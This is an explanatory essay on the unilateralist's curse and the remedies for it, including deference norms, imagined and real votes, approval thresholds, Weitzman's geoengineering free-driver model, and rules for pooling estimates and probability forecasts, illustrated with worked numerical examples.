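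Philosophers also dispute whether people should move at all towards the views of those who disagree with them. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends the view that equally competent people should do so, while acknowledging that critics already consider it defeated. One objection is that the view undermines itself. Many competent philosophers reject it, so by its own standard, those who hold it should lose confidence in it.

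Actors who can't agree may still bargain. In another example from the post on digital minds, one organisation wants to start a movement for AI rights and another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would spoil its own. Both prefer patient technical work to having both campaigns run at once, so they can agree to do the technical work instead. This works because they share goals and each has something to give up.

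### When asking would release the secret

Sometimes actors can't consult others without doing the thing they are unsure about. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. The scientists can't ask the world's virologists whether to publish without revealing the discovery to them.

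Even confidential consultation is risky, because everyone who learns the secret can release it. In the basic model, if a scientist tells four colleagues about a discovery whose publication is worth −1, and all five follow the naive rule, the chance of release rises from 16% to 58%. Consultation is therefore safe only with people who have already agreed to accept the group's decision.

It is better to ask before the dangerous result exists. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend judging the hazard before anyone does the work. Colleagues can then discuss whether an experiment is wise without anyone knowing how to repeat it, though the question itself may hint at what is possible. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* notes that scientific incentives discourage researchers from getting early advice. It also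 leaves out citations to hazards that are already public, because each link makes dangerous details a little easier to find.

### Giving up the freedom to act

Bostrom and colleagues call their other approach moral deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Actors keep their own beliefs about the initiative but let the group, or one of its members, decide whether to act on them.

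Philosophers usually use "moral deference" to mean adopting a moral belief because other people hold it. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, reports that many writers find this distinctively problematic. Their objection doesn't apply to a nation that refrains from spraying aerosols but remains convinced that spraying would do good.

The simplest norm of this kind is "tallest decides". The tallest person able to carry out the initiative does so if and only if they think its value is above zero, and everyone else refrains. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so the tallest person's estimate is in effect a random draw and is right on average however large the group. With V* at −1, the norm cuts the chance of a harmful launch among twenty actors from 97% to 16%, the same as for a single actor.

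With four actors and the prior from the discounting example, the norm yields an average of 0.28 per initiative, compared with 0.23 under the naive rule and 0.33 with the best threshold. An arbitrary rule that ignores three of the four estimates thus provides about half the benefit of the full Bayesian calculation. (A matching norm for the blocking case would let only the tallest use their veto.)

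Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend the norm of letting the tallest member decide. It doesn't protect the group if that person is biased or badly mistaken, and hardly anyone would accept such a rule. The actors must also know who else is in the group, or they can't tell whether they are the tallest.

They are more favorable to a norm of deferring to existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone followed it. These laws and customs often already have public support. For example, in the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that was especially open to misuse. The agreement had no legal force, but it meant that an author's own optimism no longer decided whether such material was published.

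Armstrong's reply accepts the article's argument, but he thinks that institutions already handle many cases. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer screening, though the software warns of possible side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on, because drug development has many later stages for catching dangers. Discounting the estimate of the drug's value then would only stop a drug that others are better placed to judge.

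The norm fails where the institutions are missing. If actors defer to national laws on a matter that affects the whole world, the most optimistic nation permits the project, and the curse recurs among nations. Armstrong finds the same gap in rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies. When lead was first added to petrol in the 1920s, governments had little ability to catch pollution, so he argues that the additive's designer should have taken much more care. Bostrom and colleagues concede that existing procedures may also be biased.

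Another argument for deferring to law doesn't depend on the law making fewer mistakes. Kant held that people who act on their own view in a dispute about rights claim an authority over others that they deny to those others. The philosopher David Enoch objects that such people act on the view because they think it is correct, not because it is theirs. Koltonski (2021), in *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law*, replies with an analogy to games such as baseball. If players can reasonably disagree about whether a move is legal and nobody has the authority to settle it, a player who goes ahead has in effect ruled for everyone.

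On this view, a nation that sprays aerosols wrongs the nineteen that object even if the project turns out well, at least if the dispute resembles one about rights. Enoch's objection has much less force against Bostrom and colleagues, because they give the optimistic nation a reason to think its belief is false rather than accusing it of giving that belief special weight.

### The imagined vote

If actors can't communicate and no institution covers the case, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor imagine a vote and go ahead if and only if it judges that a majority of those able to carry out the initiative would approve. If five actors all predict the vote correctly and V* is −1, the chance of a harmful launch is 3%, the same as with a real vote. Under the naive rule, it is 58%.

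Even an unbiased actor gains nothing from imagining a vote if its own estimate is its only evidence about what the others think, and good and bad initiatives are equally common. With a standard normal prior and errors, an actor whose estimate is +1 should expect the true value to be +0.5, and should therefore expect most of the others to have positive estimates too. The same holds for any estimate above zero. The actor will therefore predict a majority in favour whenever it is in favour itself, so the imagined vote gives the same result as the naive rule.

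The norm can help only if actors know something more about each other, such as what the others have said in public. Even then, people may overestimate how many agree with them, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. Suppose the other actors' estimates average −1 and everyone has good evidence of this, but each actor predicts an average halfway between −1 and its own estimate. An actor will then predict approval if its own estimate is above +1, which takes an error of more than two standard deviations. The chance that somebody launches the initiative is 11% with five actors and 37% with twenty. If each prediction lies three quarters of the way from −1 to the actor's own estimate, the chances are 38% and 85%.

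The actor who most overrates the project also most overrates the support for it, so the error is largest in the actor most likely to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the norm still helps somewhat if the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic. The norm does help in these examples, but its benefit shrinks as the group grows.

### Who counts as the group

Bostrom and colleagues define both the real and the imagined vote as a vote among those able to carry out the initiative. They acknowledge reasons for choosing a different group of voters, although this one is often easy to identify.

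One reason is that only optimistic actors may acquire the ability to act. Suppose twenty nations consider building aircraft to spray aerosols, V* is −1, and only nations with positive estimates build them. On average, about three will. If these nations then vote and haven't changed their minds, they will approve the launch unanimously. The seventeen or so that judged the project harmful have no vote because they didn't build aircraft. The chance of a harmful launch is still 97%, the same as without a vote.

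Including all competent judges would correct this bias, but someone has to decide who is competent, and an enthusiast may think that anyone who objects doesn't understand the project. Including everyone affected also has a moral justification. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour an initiative that almost all of the millions affected consider harmful. It would be strange to call those two a majority. Consulting a wider group can also favour action, as when a whistleblower's colleagues would vote against a leak that the public would welcome.

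Affected people may lack the information they need, and in the HIV case nobody can give it to them without releasing it. The scientists could instead ask whether outsiders who knew what they know would want the discovery published in a world that doesn't yet have it. This avoids the leak, but the scientists would be guessing the opinions of people who have never considered the question, with little except their own opinions to guide them.

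The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick writes that supporters and opponents of genetic editing widely agree on the need for public deliberation before anyone releases edited organisms into the wild. If the organisms are mosquitoes on one of the Florida Keys, the residents should be able to influence the proposal and to say no. There is less agreement about whether a regional, national or international public should also deliberate. If many communities are included, giving each a veto would create the blocking case, in which the most pessimistic one decides.

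Bostrom and colleagues also describe a case for excluding an actor from the vote even though it is able to act. In their example, four of five nations agree to vote on a geoengineering project and accept the result. The fifth wants a vote too but will go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, because it would influence what the others do without giving up any of its own freedom. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept such votes in future. But the fifth nation can go ahead whether or not it gets a vote, and if one nation's spraying is enough to produce the whole effect, the other four can't prevent that effect by voting against the project.

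### Too much conformity

The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that people may already follow the principle unconsciously, in which case adopting it deliberately would make them too cautious. For example, if four actors already have the best threshold of 1 by instinct, and each then raises it to 2 to follow the principle deliberately, their average value per initiative falls from 0.33 to about 0.23, which is no better than under the naive rule. Bostrom and colleagues accept this reasoning and say that the principle is right only where the curse outweighs any existing bias against acting alone.

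A more serious problem is that people often learn whether something works by trying it. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) simulated groups of ten scientists choosing repeatedly between two treatments, one of which succeeded 50% of the time and the other 55%. Each scientist saw the results of the colleagues they were connected to and updated their beliefs correctly, but also preferred to do what those colleagues were doing. When this preference was very weak, the whole group ended up using the better treatment 96% of the time. When it was fairly strong, they did so 55% of the time, little better than chance.

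In many of these runs, some scientists privately favoured the better treatment but never used it, so they produced no data that could have persuaded the others. Weatherall and O'Connor compare them to Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century doctor who knew that variolation, an early form of inoculation, protected people against smallpox, but hesitated to perform it in front of other English physicians. Anyone who judged doctors' opinions by what they did would have underestimated the support for variolation, which is the reverse of the false-consensus problem.

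These scientists conformed because they liked to match their colleagues, whereas under the principle of conformity, people hold back only in unilateralist situations. The treatments were also repeatable, and one doctor's choice didn't commit everybody. But if someone releases a virus's genetic sequence and the results are bad, the group can't undo the release. The simulation is therefore a strong argument against extending the principle to small, reversible trials, but a much weaker one against applying it to irreversible actions.

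"Defy in thought" also assumes that people will keep thinking for themselves when they are not free to act. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) describes why they might not. A group needs independent judgement only occasionally, when conditions change and its routine fails, but its members must maintain the ability all the time. If they value approval too much to do so, the group can settle into a "conformity trap" even if nobody is hostile to dissent. The choice of norm affects how much reason members have to form their own judgements. If the tallest nation always decides, the other nineteen have little reason to pay for their own climate research, whereas a nation with a vote has at least some reason to form a well-informed opinion.

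## Requiring several approvals

Discounting and deference both rely on each actor to hold itself back. A group can instead agree to go ahead with an initiative only if at least k of its n members approve, and let each member vote on its own judgment. Setting k = 1 lets any member act alone, and setting k = n requires unanimity.

If each member independently approves with probability p, the chance that the initiative goes ahead is the sum, over every j from k to n, of

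C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. With standard normal errors, p is 0.159 when V* is −1 and 0.841 when V* is +1. The table gives the results for five members. Its last column assumes that the two kinds of initiative are equally common, so a group that never made a mistake would average 0.50.

| Approvals required | Chance of going ahead when V* = −1 | Chance of going ahead when V* = +1 | Average error of the deciding estimate | Average value per initiative |
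|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 99.99% | +1.16 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% | +0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3% | 97% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% | −0.50 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42% | −1.16 | 0.21 |

Requiring a second approval cuts harmful launches by more than two thirds, and the group still misses only about one good initiative in 360. Requiring a fifth prevents very few harmful launches, because requiring four already stops nearly all of them, but it blocks about half of the good initiatives that would otherwise have gone ahead.

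The fourth column shows why. An initiative gets k approvals exactly when the k-th highest estimate is above zero, so the member with that estimate in effect decides. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) uses this fact to treat auctions and jury votes as one problem. An approval rule moves the decision from the most optimistic member towards the middle of the group, without making anybody's estimate more accurate. Under majority rule, the deciding estimate is right on average. Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote comes close to what an all-knowing actor could achieve. With the standard normal prior used for discounting, a majority vote among five members averages 0.35 per initiative, out of a possible 0.40.

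### How many approvals are best

Majority rule performs best in the table partly because the good and bad initiatives there are equally common and equally large. Economists had studied the general problem long before anyone named the curse. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared a "polyarchy", in which any one unit can accept a project, with a "hierarchy", in which every level has to approve it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees that need k approvals and worked out the best k.

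Their answer depends on the quantity

β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁),

where α is the share of projects that are good, z₁ is the gain from accepting a good one and z₂ is the loss from accepting a bad one. If β is 1, a project picked at random is worth nothing on average. If it is 9, the bad projects would together do nine times as much harm as the good ones would do good. A committee should go ahead on exactly j approvals if that result is sufficiently more likely for a good project than for a bad one:

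Pr(j approvals | good) / Pr(j approvals | bad) > β.

In the five-member example, each member is right 84% of the time whether the initiative is good or bad, so each approval multiplies the odds that it is good by 5.3 and each refusal divides them by 5.3. An approval and a refusal cancel out, so the votes' combined effect depends only on the margin between them. A 3–2 vote in favor multiplies the odds by 5.3, a 4–1 vote by 149, and a unanimous vote by about 4,200.

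Majority rule is therefore best for any β between 0.19 and 5.3. Requiring four approvals is best between 5.3 and 149, and unanimity is best between 149 and 4,200. Above 4,200, even five approvals don't justify going ahead. If good projects help as much as bad ones harm, but nine in ten projects are bad, β is 9 and the group should require four approvals. Letting any one member act alone is the best of the five rules only if β is below 1/149. If good and bad projects are equally common, this means that missing a good one must be at least about 150 times as bad as launching a bad one.

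A group doesn't always need more approvals when the possible harm is greater, because members also recognise a great harm more easily. If the good initiatives are still worth +1 but the bad ones are worth −2, each member approves a bad initiative only 2% of the time, and the best k falls from three to two even though β has doubled. The group needs more approvals when dangers are hard to recognise. If β is 1 but members approve bad initiatives half the time, the best k rises to four.

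A fixed number of approvals also gives less protection as a group grows. If two approvals are enough, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 18% of the time in a group of five and 85% of the time in a group of twenty. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best k rises with the size of the committee, but by less than one for each added member. When members are equally likely to make either kind of mistake, it rises by about one for every two members added. With β at 9, the best rule is four approvals out of five, 12 out of 21 or 52 out of 101. In all three, approvals must outnumber refusals by three, which is equally strong evidence whatever the group's size. Requiring 80% approval from a large group because it works for five people would therefore make the group far too cautious.

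Approvals take time and effort, so Sah and Stiglitz also count evaluations. A committee of five always needs five evaluations, while a hierarchy of five levels stops at the first refusal. With the error rates in the table, the hierarchy averages 1.2 evaluations on a bad project and 3.6 on a good one. But its levels evaluate a project one after another, so it is slow to approve good projects that are urgent.

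A mistaken missile launch would be catastrophic, and launching an American Minuteman II requires three people to act. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes how the President must first authorise the launch, after which two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both.

Requiring several approvals makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a failure to act. Naumov and Tao count a person as responsible for an outcome if that person could, at some point, have made sure it didn't happen. By this test, all three people are responsible for a launch, but none is responsible if the missiles should have flown and didn't, because none could have guaranteed a launch. In a simultaneous vote that needs three approvals out of five, no single member is responsible for either result. Naumov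 and Tao prove that someone is responsible for every outcome only if, however events unfold, one person can at some point settle the matter either way. A group that gives nobody that power has to accept some loss of individual responsibility.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for majorities dates from 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each member votes correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, and independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (taking odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

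The second part follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, and if p is above one half, the correct votes are a majority. Members who are right 84% of the time produce a correct majority 93% of the time in a group of three and 97% of the time in a group of five. Even if members are right only 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The optimists who make a large group dangerous when one approval is enough do little harm when a majority is needed, because they are outnumbered.

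Independence is the condition real groups most often fail to meet. A secret ballot prevents members from influencing each other's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that votes can still be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. It describes a more realistic theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten, and each member is then right 80% of the time. In the tenth case the evidence is misleading, and each member is right only 20% of the time. Overall, a single member is right 74% of the time. A majority vote in a very large group is right 90% of the time, and adding more members can't improve on that, because most of them will still be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

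Shared errors weaken strict rules the most. If half the variance of the five members' errors is common to all of them, the chance of launching an initiative worth −1 rises from 3% to 11% under majority rule and from 0.01% to 1.5% under unanimity. When one approval is enough, the chance falls from 58% to 41%, because the members' errors are less independent and the group has fewer separate chances to go wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that, for committees of AI systems, every approval rule gives the same result as a single member as the correlation approaches one.

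Members also need to be similarly competent. If two people who are right 60% of the time join one who is right 84% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 76% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. Weighting the votes avoids this. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in *Jury Theorems* that the best rule generally weights each vote by the member's competence and requires some level of weighted support, which may be above or below half. Simple majority is best if the members are equally competent and the options are symmetric. With even prior odds and equally costly mistakes, someone who is right 95% of the time should outvote three people who are each right 70% of the time. However, it is hard to find out how competent people are at judging something nobody has ever tried.

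### Members who are too keen to act

All these calculations assume honest votes, but strict rules can give members reasons to vote against their own evidence, as a unanimity rule does for jurors. A group of altruists who share the goals of whoever designs the rule can avoid this by setting k, the number of approvals required, to the smallest number of favourable signals that would justify acting. A member's vote then matters only when exactly k − 1 others approve. If the others vote honestly, one more favourable signal would justify the initiative and an unfavourable one would not, so an honest vote produces the result the member wants.

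*Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2026) studies what happens when committee members are keener to act than the designer of the voting rule. In one example, each of nine members has a signal that is right two thirds of the time. The members would want to act if at least three signals were favourable, but the designer wants at least five. If the designer requires five approvals, a member with an unfavourable signal reasons that their vote matters only if exactly four others approve. Four favourable signals are more than enough for this member, so they approve too. Requiring five approvals therefore leads members to hide the evidence that the designer wanted to collect.

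The best rule lets an initiative go ahead only if the number of approvals falls between a lower and an upper limit. A member who approves dishonestly then risks pushing the count over the upper limit and stopping the initiative. The upper limit rarely stops an initiative that should go ahead, because even when acting is right, all nine signals are favourable less than 3% of the time. Kattwinkel and Winter note that ancient Jewish law had a rule of this kind, under which a court acquitted a defendant in a capital case if the judges unanimously found him guilty.

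A rule that rejects a project because everyone supports it would be hard to use outside a courtroom. Nine supporters would have a reason to meet beforehand and choose someone to dissent, and the public would want to know why unanimous support had made a project fail. Requiring unanimous approval also has problems if some members have a private interest in refusing. Kattwinkel and Winter cite work by Bouton and colleagues, who argue that in this case unanimity does worse than a majority rule that also gives members a veto.

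### Weitzman's free driver

So far the members have disagreed only about the facts. Countries may also disagree about aerosols because they want different things. A hot country may gain from cooling that harms a cold one, and both may have estimated the effects correctly.

*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) shows that a company that needs everyone's approval behaves roughly as if it valued each option as highly as its least enthusiastic member does. If one approval is enough, it behaves roughly like its most enthusiastic member. Requiring unanimity therefore makes a company more cautious than letting any member act alone, even when members differ only in their preferences and nobody has misjudged anything.

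Weitzman applies similar reasoning to a global action whose level can vary. Each country i prefers some level of aerosols, xᵢ, and spraying is so cheap that cost doesn't hold anyone back. He cites an estimate of about $8 billion a year to offset this century's projected warming. He also assumes that countries can't easily undo one another's spraying. If every country is free to act, the actual level y is then

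y = max xᵢ.

The keenest country, which Weitzman calls the dominant free driver, sets the level for everybody, and all the others get more than they wanted.

To find a better level, Weitzman gives every person the same simple loss function. Each unit of aerosols above a person's preferred level costs λ, and each unit below it costs 1 − λ. He takes λ to be more than one half, because overdoing geoengineering seems more dangerous than underdoing it. Let F(y) be the share of the world's people who prefer y or less. Raising the level slightly above y costs each of them λ per unit and saves everyone else 1 − λ per unit, so the total loss per person changes at the rate

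λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) − (1 − λ).

The loss falls while F(y) is below 1 − λ and rises once F(y) is above it, so the best level is where F(y) reaches 1 − λ. Weitzman suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", that overdoing it is three times as bad as underdoing it. This makes λ three quarters, so the best level is the one that a quarter of the world's people would consider high enough.

A vote can find this level without anyone calculating it. Raising the level requires the approval of a share λ of the voters, and lowering it requires only 1 − λ. Suppose λ is three quarters. If the level is too low, more than three quarters of the voters want to raise it, so they can. If it is too high, more than a quarter want to lower it, which is enough to do so. Majority rule is the special case in which both errors are equally bad.

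For example, suppose five countries with equal populations prefer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. If each is free to spray, the level is 10. Under Weitzman's rule, four of the five countries support going from 0 to 1, which is enough. Only three support going from 1 to 2, which isn't enough, and only one wants to return to 0, so the level stays at 1. The total loss for one person from each country is 3.75 at this level, 25.5 at the free driver's level of 10, and 4 with no aerosols. In this case, a complete ban would be nearly as good as the best rule and far better than letting each country spray freely.

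Weitzman's supermajority rule is close to requiring four approvals out of five, but for a different reason. The country that wants 10 units may know everything the others know and still want 10, so their refusal gives it no reason to doubt its own judgement. Adding voters doesn't bring the group closer to a correct answer either, because the jury theorem applies only when one answer is factually correct. The best number of required approvals, k, depends on how much weight each country's losses get, and some countries lose whatever k is.

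Under Weitzman's rule, a country that wants 10 gains nothing by claiming to want 20. But the rule ignores how much each country has at stake. If the keenest country faces floods and loses ten times as much as the others for every missing unit, the level with the smallest total loss rises from 1 to 3, but the vote still gives 1. Weitzman admits that his exact result depends on assuming that everyone's losses rise at the same rates, and that he has no strong foundation for this assumption.

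### Countries that don't accept the rule

An approval rule restrains only the actors that accept it. An agreement among nations leaves the curse in place if some nations do not join, just as deference to national laws does.

Suppose four of five countries agree to go ahead only if three of them approve, and the fifth remains free to act alone. If V* is −1, the four will launch the initiative 1.4% of the time, and the fifth will launch it 16% of the time. The total chance of a harmful launch is 17%, compared with 3% if all five had joined and 58% if there were no agreement. A stricter rule among the four would barely help, since even a complete ban on their own spraying would leave the chance at 16%. If fifteen of twenty countries join, the five outsiders alone bring the chance to 58%, the same as for five countries with no agreement.

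These figures assume that a country's decision to stay out has nothing to do with its opinion of the project. But a country that expects to be outvoted has the most reason to stay out. If the most optimistic of the five countries is always the one that refuses to join, the agreement does not reduce the chance of a harmful launch, which remains at least 58%. Countries should therefore agree on the rule before they form views on a particular project, while none of them knows whether it will be the optimist. Even then, the agreement works only if the optimist stays in it after losing the vote.

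Getting actors to accept a rule requiring several approvals is harder when their preferences differ. In Weitzman's model, a free driver that stays out still sets the level at 10, whatever the others decide. An altruist might join once it understood the curse, but a free driver would be giving up something it really wants, so it needs a reward or the threat of a penalty. Weitzman proposes an assembly, with votes in proportion to population, and an executive that can penalise countries that disobey it. He concedes that binding international votes have very few precedents and that the proposal is "almost surely" naive.

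Physical control can prevent people from ignoring an approval rule. The officers at a missile site can't opt out of the two-person rule, because the launch equipment won't work without both keys. A group could do something similar for any initiative that depends on equipment or materials under its joint control. But a country with its own aircraft and sulphur could release aerosols without anyone else's help, so an approval rule can work only if that country chooses to obey it or fears the consequences of breaking it.

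## Combining the estimates into one

A vote records only whether each member's estimate is above or below zero, so a member who thinks an initiative slightly harmful counts the same as one who expects a catastrophe. If members can put numbers on their views, the group can instead pool their estimates and go ahead only if the result is above zero.

Suppose five nations estimate the net value of releasing aerosols at +1.2, −0.3, −0.9, −1.4 and −2.1, in units of one standard error. If each is free to act, the nation at +1.2 sprays. The mean of the five is −0.7 and the median is −0.9, so a group that acted on either would hold back. (A majority vote in effect uses the median.)

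A Bayesian estimate also takes account of how valuable such initiatives tend to be. With a standard normal prior and independent standard normal errors, it is

E[V* | x₁, …, x₅] = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) / (5 + 1) = −3.5/6 = −0.58.

The prior works like a sixth estimate, at zero. Given all five estimates, the chance that the aerosols would do good is about 8%.

Bostrom and colleagues list acting on the group's best joint estimate as one strategy and note that it requires the most communication. With the same prior, this strategy yields an average of 0.36 per initiative for five actors, compared with 0.21 under the naive rule and 0.35 under a majority vote. Sharing numerical estimates therefore adds little to a majority vote when the members are equally competent and their errors are normally distributed. It can still change a particular decision. If three nations estimate a project's value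 at +0.1 and two estimate it at −3, a majority vote approves the project even though the mean estimate is −1.14.

If the errors are normally distributed, the mean is more accurate than the median, and the median of five estimates is only about as accurate as the mean of 3.5 estimates. But large mistakes affect the median less. If someone types +12 instead of +1.2, the mean jumps to +1.46 and the median stays at −0.9. The optimistic nation could raise the mean just as much by exaggerating its estimate.

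As with votes, more reliable members should get more weight. If members' errors are independent, the best weight for each member is proportional to one over the variance of its errors, so a nation whose errors are typically half as large should count four times as much. If the optimist's errors were typically half as large as those of the other four, the weighted mean would be +0.01, almost break-even.

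Members should report their estimates without discounting them first. Discounting corrects for the highest estimate deciding the outcome, which no longer happens once the group pools its estimates. If all five members subtract the highest estimate's average overshoot of 1.16 before reporting, the group accepts an initiative worth +1 only 36% of the time, instead of 99%.

### When only the optimist's estimate is available

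Often nobody has collected the estimates, and all there is to go on is the enthusiast's +1.2. Any noisy estimate should move towards what is typical for initiatives of its kind, an adjustment that statisticians call shrinkage. If the prior is centred on zero with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², an estimate x shrinks to

x × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

which is +0.6 in this case. That would be the end of the matter if the nation had been picked at random. If it is known to be the most optimistic of five, the estimate falls further, to about +0.05.

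This is the same correction as in discounting, where the best threshold for five actors is about 1.13. An optimist at +1.2 who discounts perfectly would therefore still spray, though only just. If it saw the other four estimates, it would decide not to, because they bring the joint estimate down to −0.58. Knowing how much lower the other estimates are is much more informative than knowing only that they are lower.

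A single decision-maker who compares many projects faces a related problem, the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler analysed in 2006. The blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes three projects that are all worth zero. If the estimates have a standard error of one, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with thirty projects the highest averages about 2. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink every estimate before choosing.

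Shrinking equally noisy estimates lowers expectations but leaves their ranking unchanged. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking them can change which option is chosen. A commenter on the post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, one of them reliably labeled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels could be wrong by almost 20, and the highest read 60. Anyone who trusted the labels would have picked the box labeled 60 and got 45 coins instead of 50.

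Shrinkage alone is enough for unrelated projects, since a low estimate of one is not evidence about the value of another. But the five nations are all estimating the same project, so each low estimate is also evidence that the optimist's estimate is too high.

The usual objection is that nobody knows the right prior. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, accepts that the Bayesian method removes the curse but raises the problem of where the probability distributions come from. This is a serious difficulty for a single estimate, but pooling makes the choice of prior matter much less. If the prior is three times as wide, the optimist's +1.2 shrinks to +1.08 rather than +0.6, before any correction for being the highest. The joint estimate from all five nations only moves from −0.58 to −0.68.

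### Correlated errors

All of this assumes that the nations make independent errors, and averaging can't remove an error they share. Suppose each error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the mean of n estimates is then

σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The mean of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.7 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/r, which is 2 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this equivalence between dependent and independent sources in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and derived limits on how precise the combined information can be.

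With a correlation of 0.5, the joint estimate for the aerosols rises from −0.58 to −0.44, and the chance that they would do good rises from 8% to 24%. The group should still hold back, but with much less confidence.

Correlation weakens the curse as well as the benefit of pooling. The table shows what happens to five actors when V* is −1.

| Correlation between errors | Independent estimates that five are worth | Average error of the highest estimate | Chance of launch if anyone can act | Chance of launch if the group acts on the mean |
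|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.16 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.04 | 51% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.82 | 41% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

Independent thinking makes a group's pooled estimate accurate, but it is dangerous when members are free to act alone. Encouraging nations to build their own climate models without an agreement to pool the results could therefore make a harmful launch more likely.

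Correlation between advisers' errors also changes the best weights, and sometimes even makes one negative. Take two advisers whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. The best combination gives the better adviser a weight of 4/3 and the worse one a weight of −1/3. When the worse adviser's estimate is the higher of the two, a shared error has probably pushed both up, and the negative weight removes part of that error. The combination has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the better adviser alone.

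### Five probabilities of disaster

People often find it easier to estimate the chance of a disaster than the net value of a project. Suppose the five nations put that chance at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Suppose also that the aerosols bring 1 unit of benefit whether or not a disaster happens, and that a disaster would do 15 units of harm. Spraying is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 1/15, or 6.7%.

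If each nation is free to act, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate, 1%. The median is 5% and the arithmetic mean is 9.6%. Another common formula, the geometric mean of odds, gives 5.2%. It turns each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), takes the fifth root of the product of the five odds, and converts the result back into a probability. The group should spray if it relies on the median or the geometric mean of odds, but not if it relies on the arithmetic mean.

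Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which each formula for combining two forecasts gives exactly the right answer. They also prove that, with two forecasts, several of the formulas, including the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds, always fall on the same side of 50%. The choice between these formulas therefore doesn't matter when a decision depends only on whether something is more likely than not. With three or more forecasts, it can matter even for those decisions. If the forecasts are 99.99%, 20% and 20%, the arithmetic mean is 47% and the geometric mean of odds is 90%. For disasters, where the acceptable risk is far below 50%, the choice can matter even with two forecasts.

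The arithmetic mean is right when exactly one of several possibilities holds and each forecast applies to one of them. If the five forecasts come from five climate models, and exactly one model is correct but each is equally likely to be it, the chance of disaster is the mean of the forecasts, 9.6%. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar argument about two experts who give 1% and 10%. Someone who doesn't know which expert to trust should average the probabilities, which gives 5.5%, rather than the log odds, which gives about 3.2%.

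If the forecasters started from the same prior π and then saw independent evidence, no average is right. The group should multiply the odds and remove the extra copies of the prior:

combined odds = o₁ o₂ o₃ o₄ o₅ × [(1 − π)/π]⁴.

The result depends heavily on π. If all five nations initially put the chance of disaster at 10%, the combined figure is 0.3%, because three of them have since found reassuring evidence. If they started at 2%, the combined figure is 75%, because three have since found evidence of danger. A group that knows only the final forecasts can't distinguish these cases, so it should also ask for each member's initial estimate.

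Wrongly multiplying odds can do more damage than wrongly averaging forecasts. In simulated betting, Tammet and colleagues found that averaging two independent forecasts made money grow about a fifth more slowly than the correct rule did. When averaging was correct, multiplying the odds lost money.

The geometric mean of odds lies between these approaches. It suits forecasters who have the same evidence and whose log odds differ only by random error. It also lets a group update on new public evidence before or after pooling and get the same answer. If new data triple the odds of disaster, the pooled forecast rises from 5.2% to 14.2% either way. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 24% if the group pools first and 21% if its members update first. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) reports that, except in trivial cases, a weighted average of probabilities can't match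 the conclusion of a Bayesian who shares the forecasters' prior and treats their forecasts as evidence.

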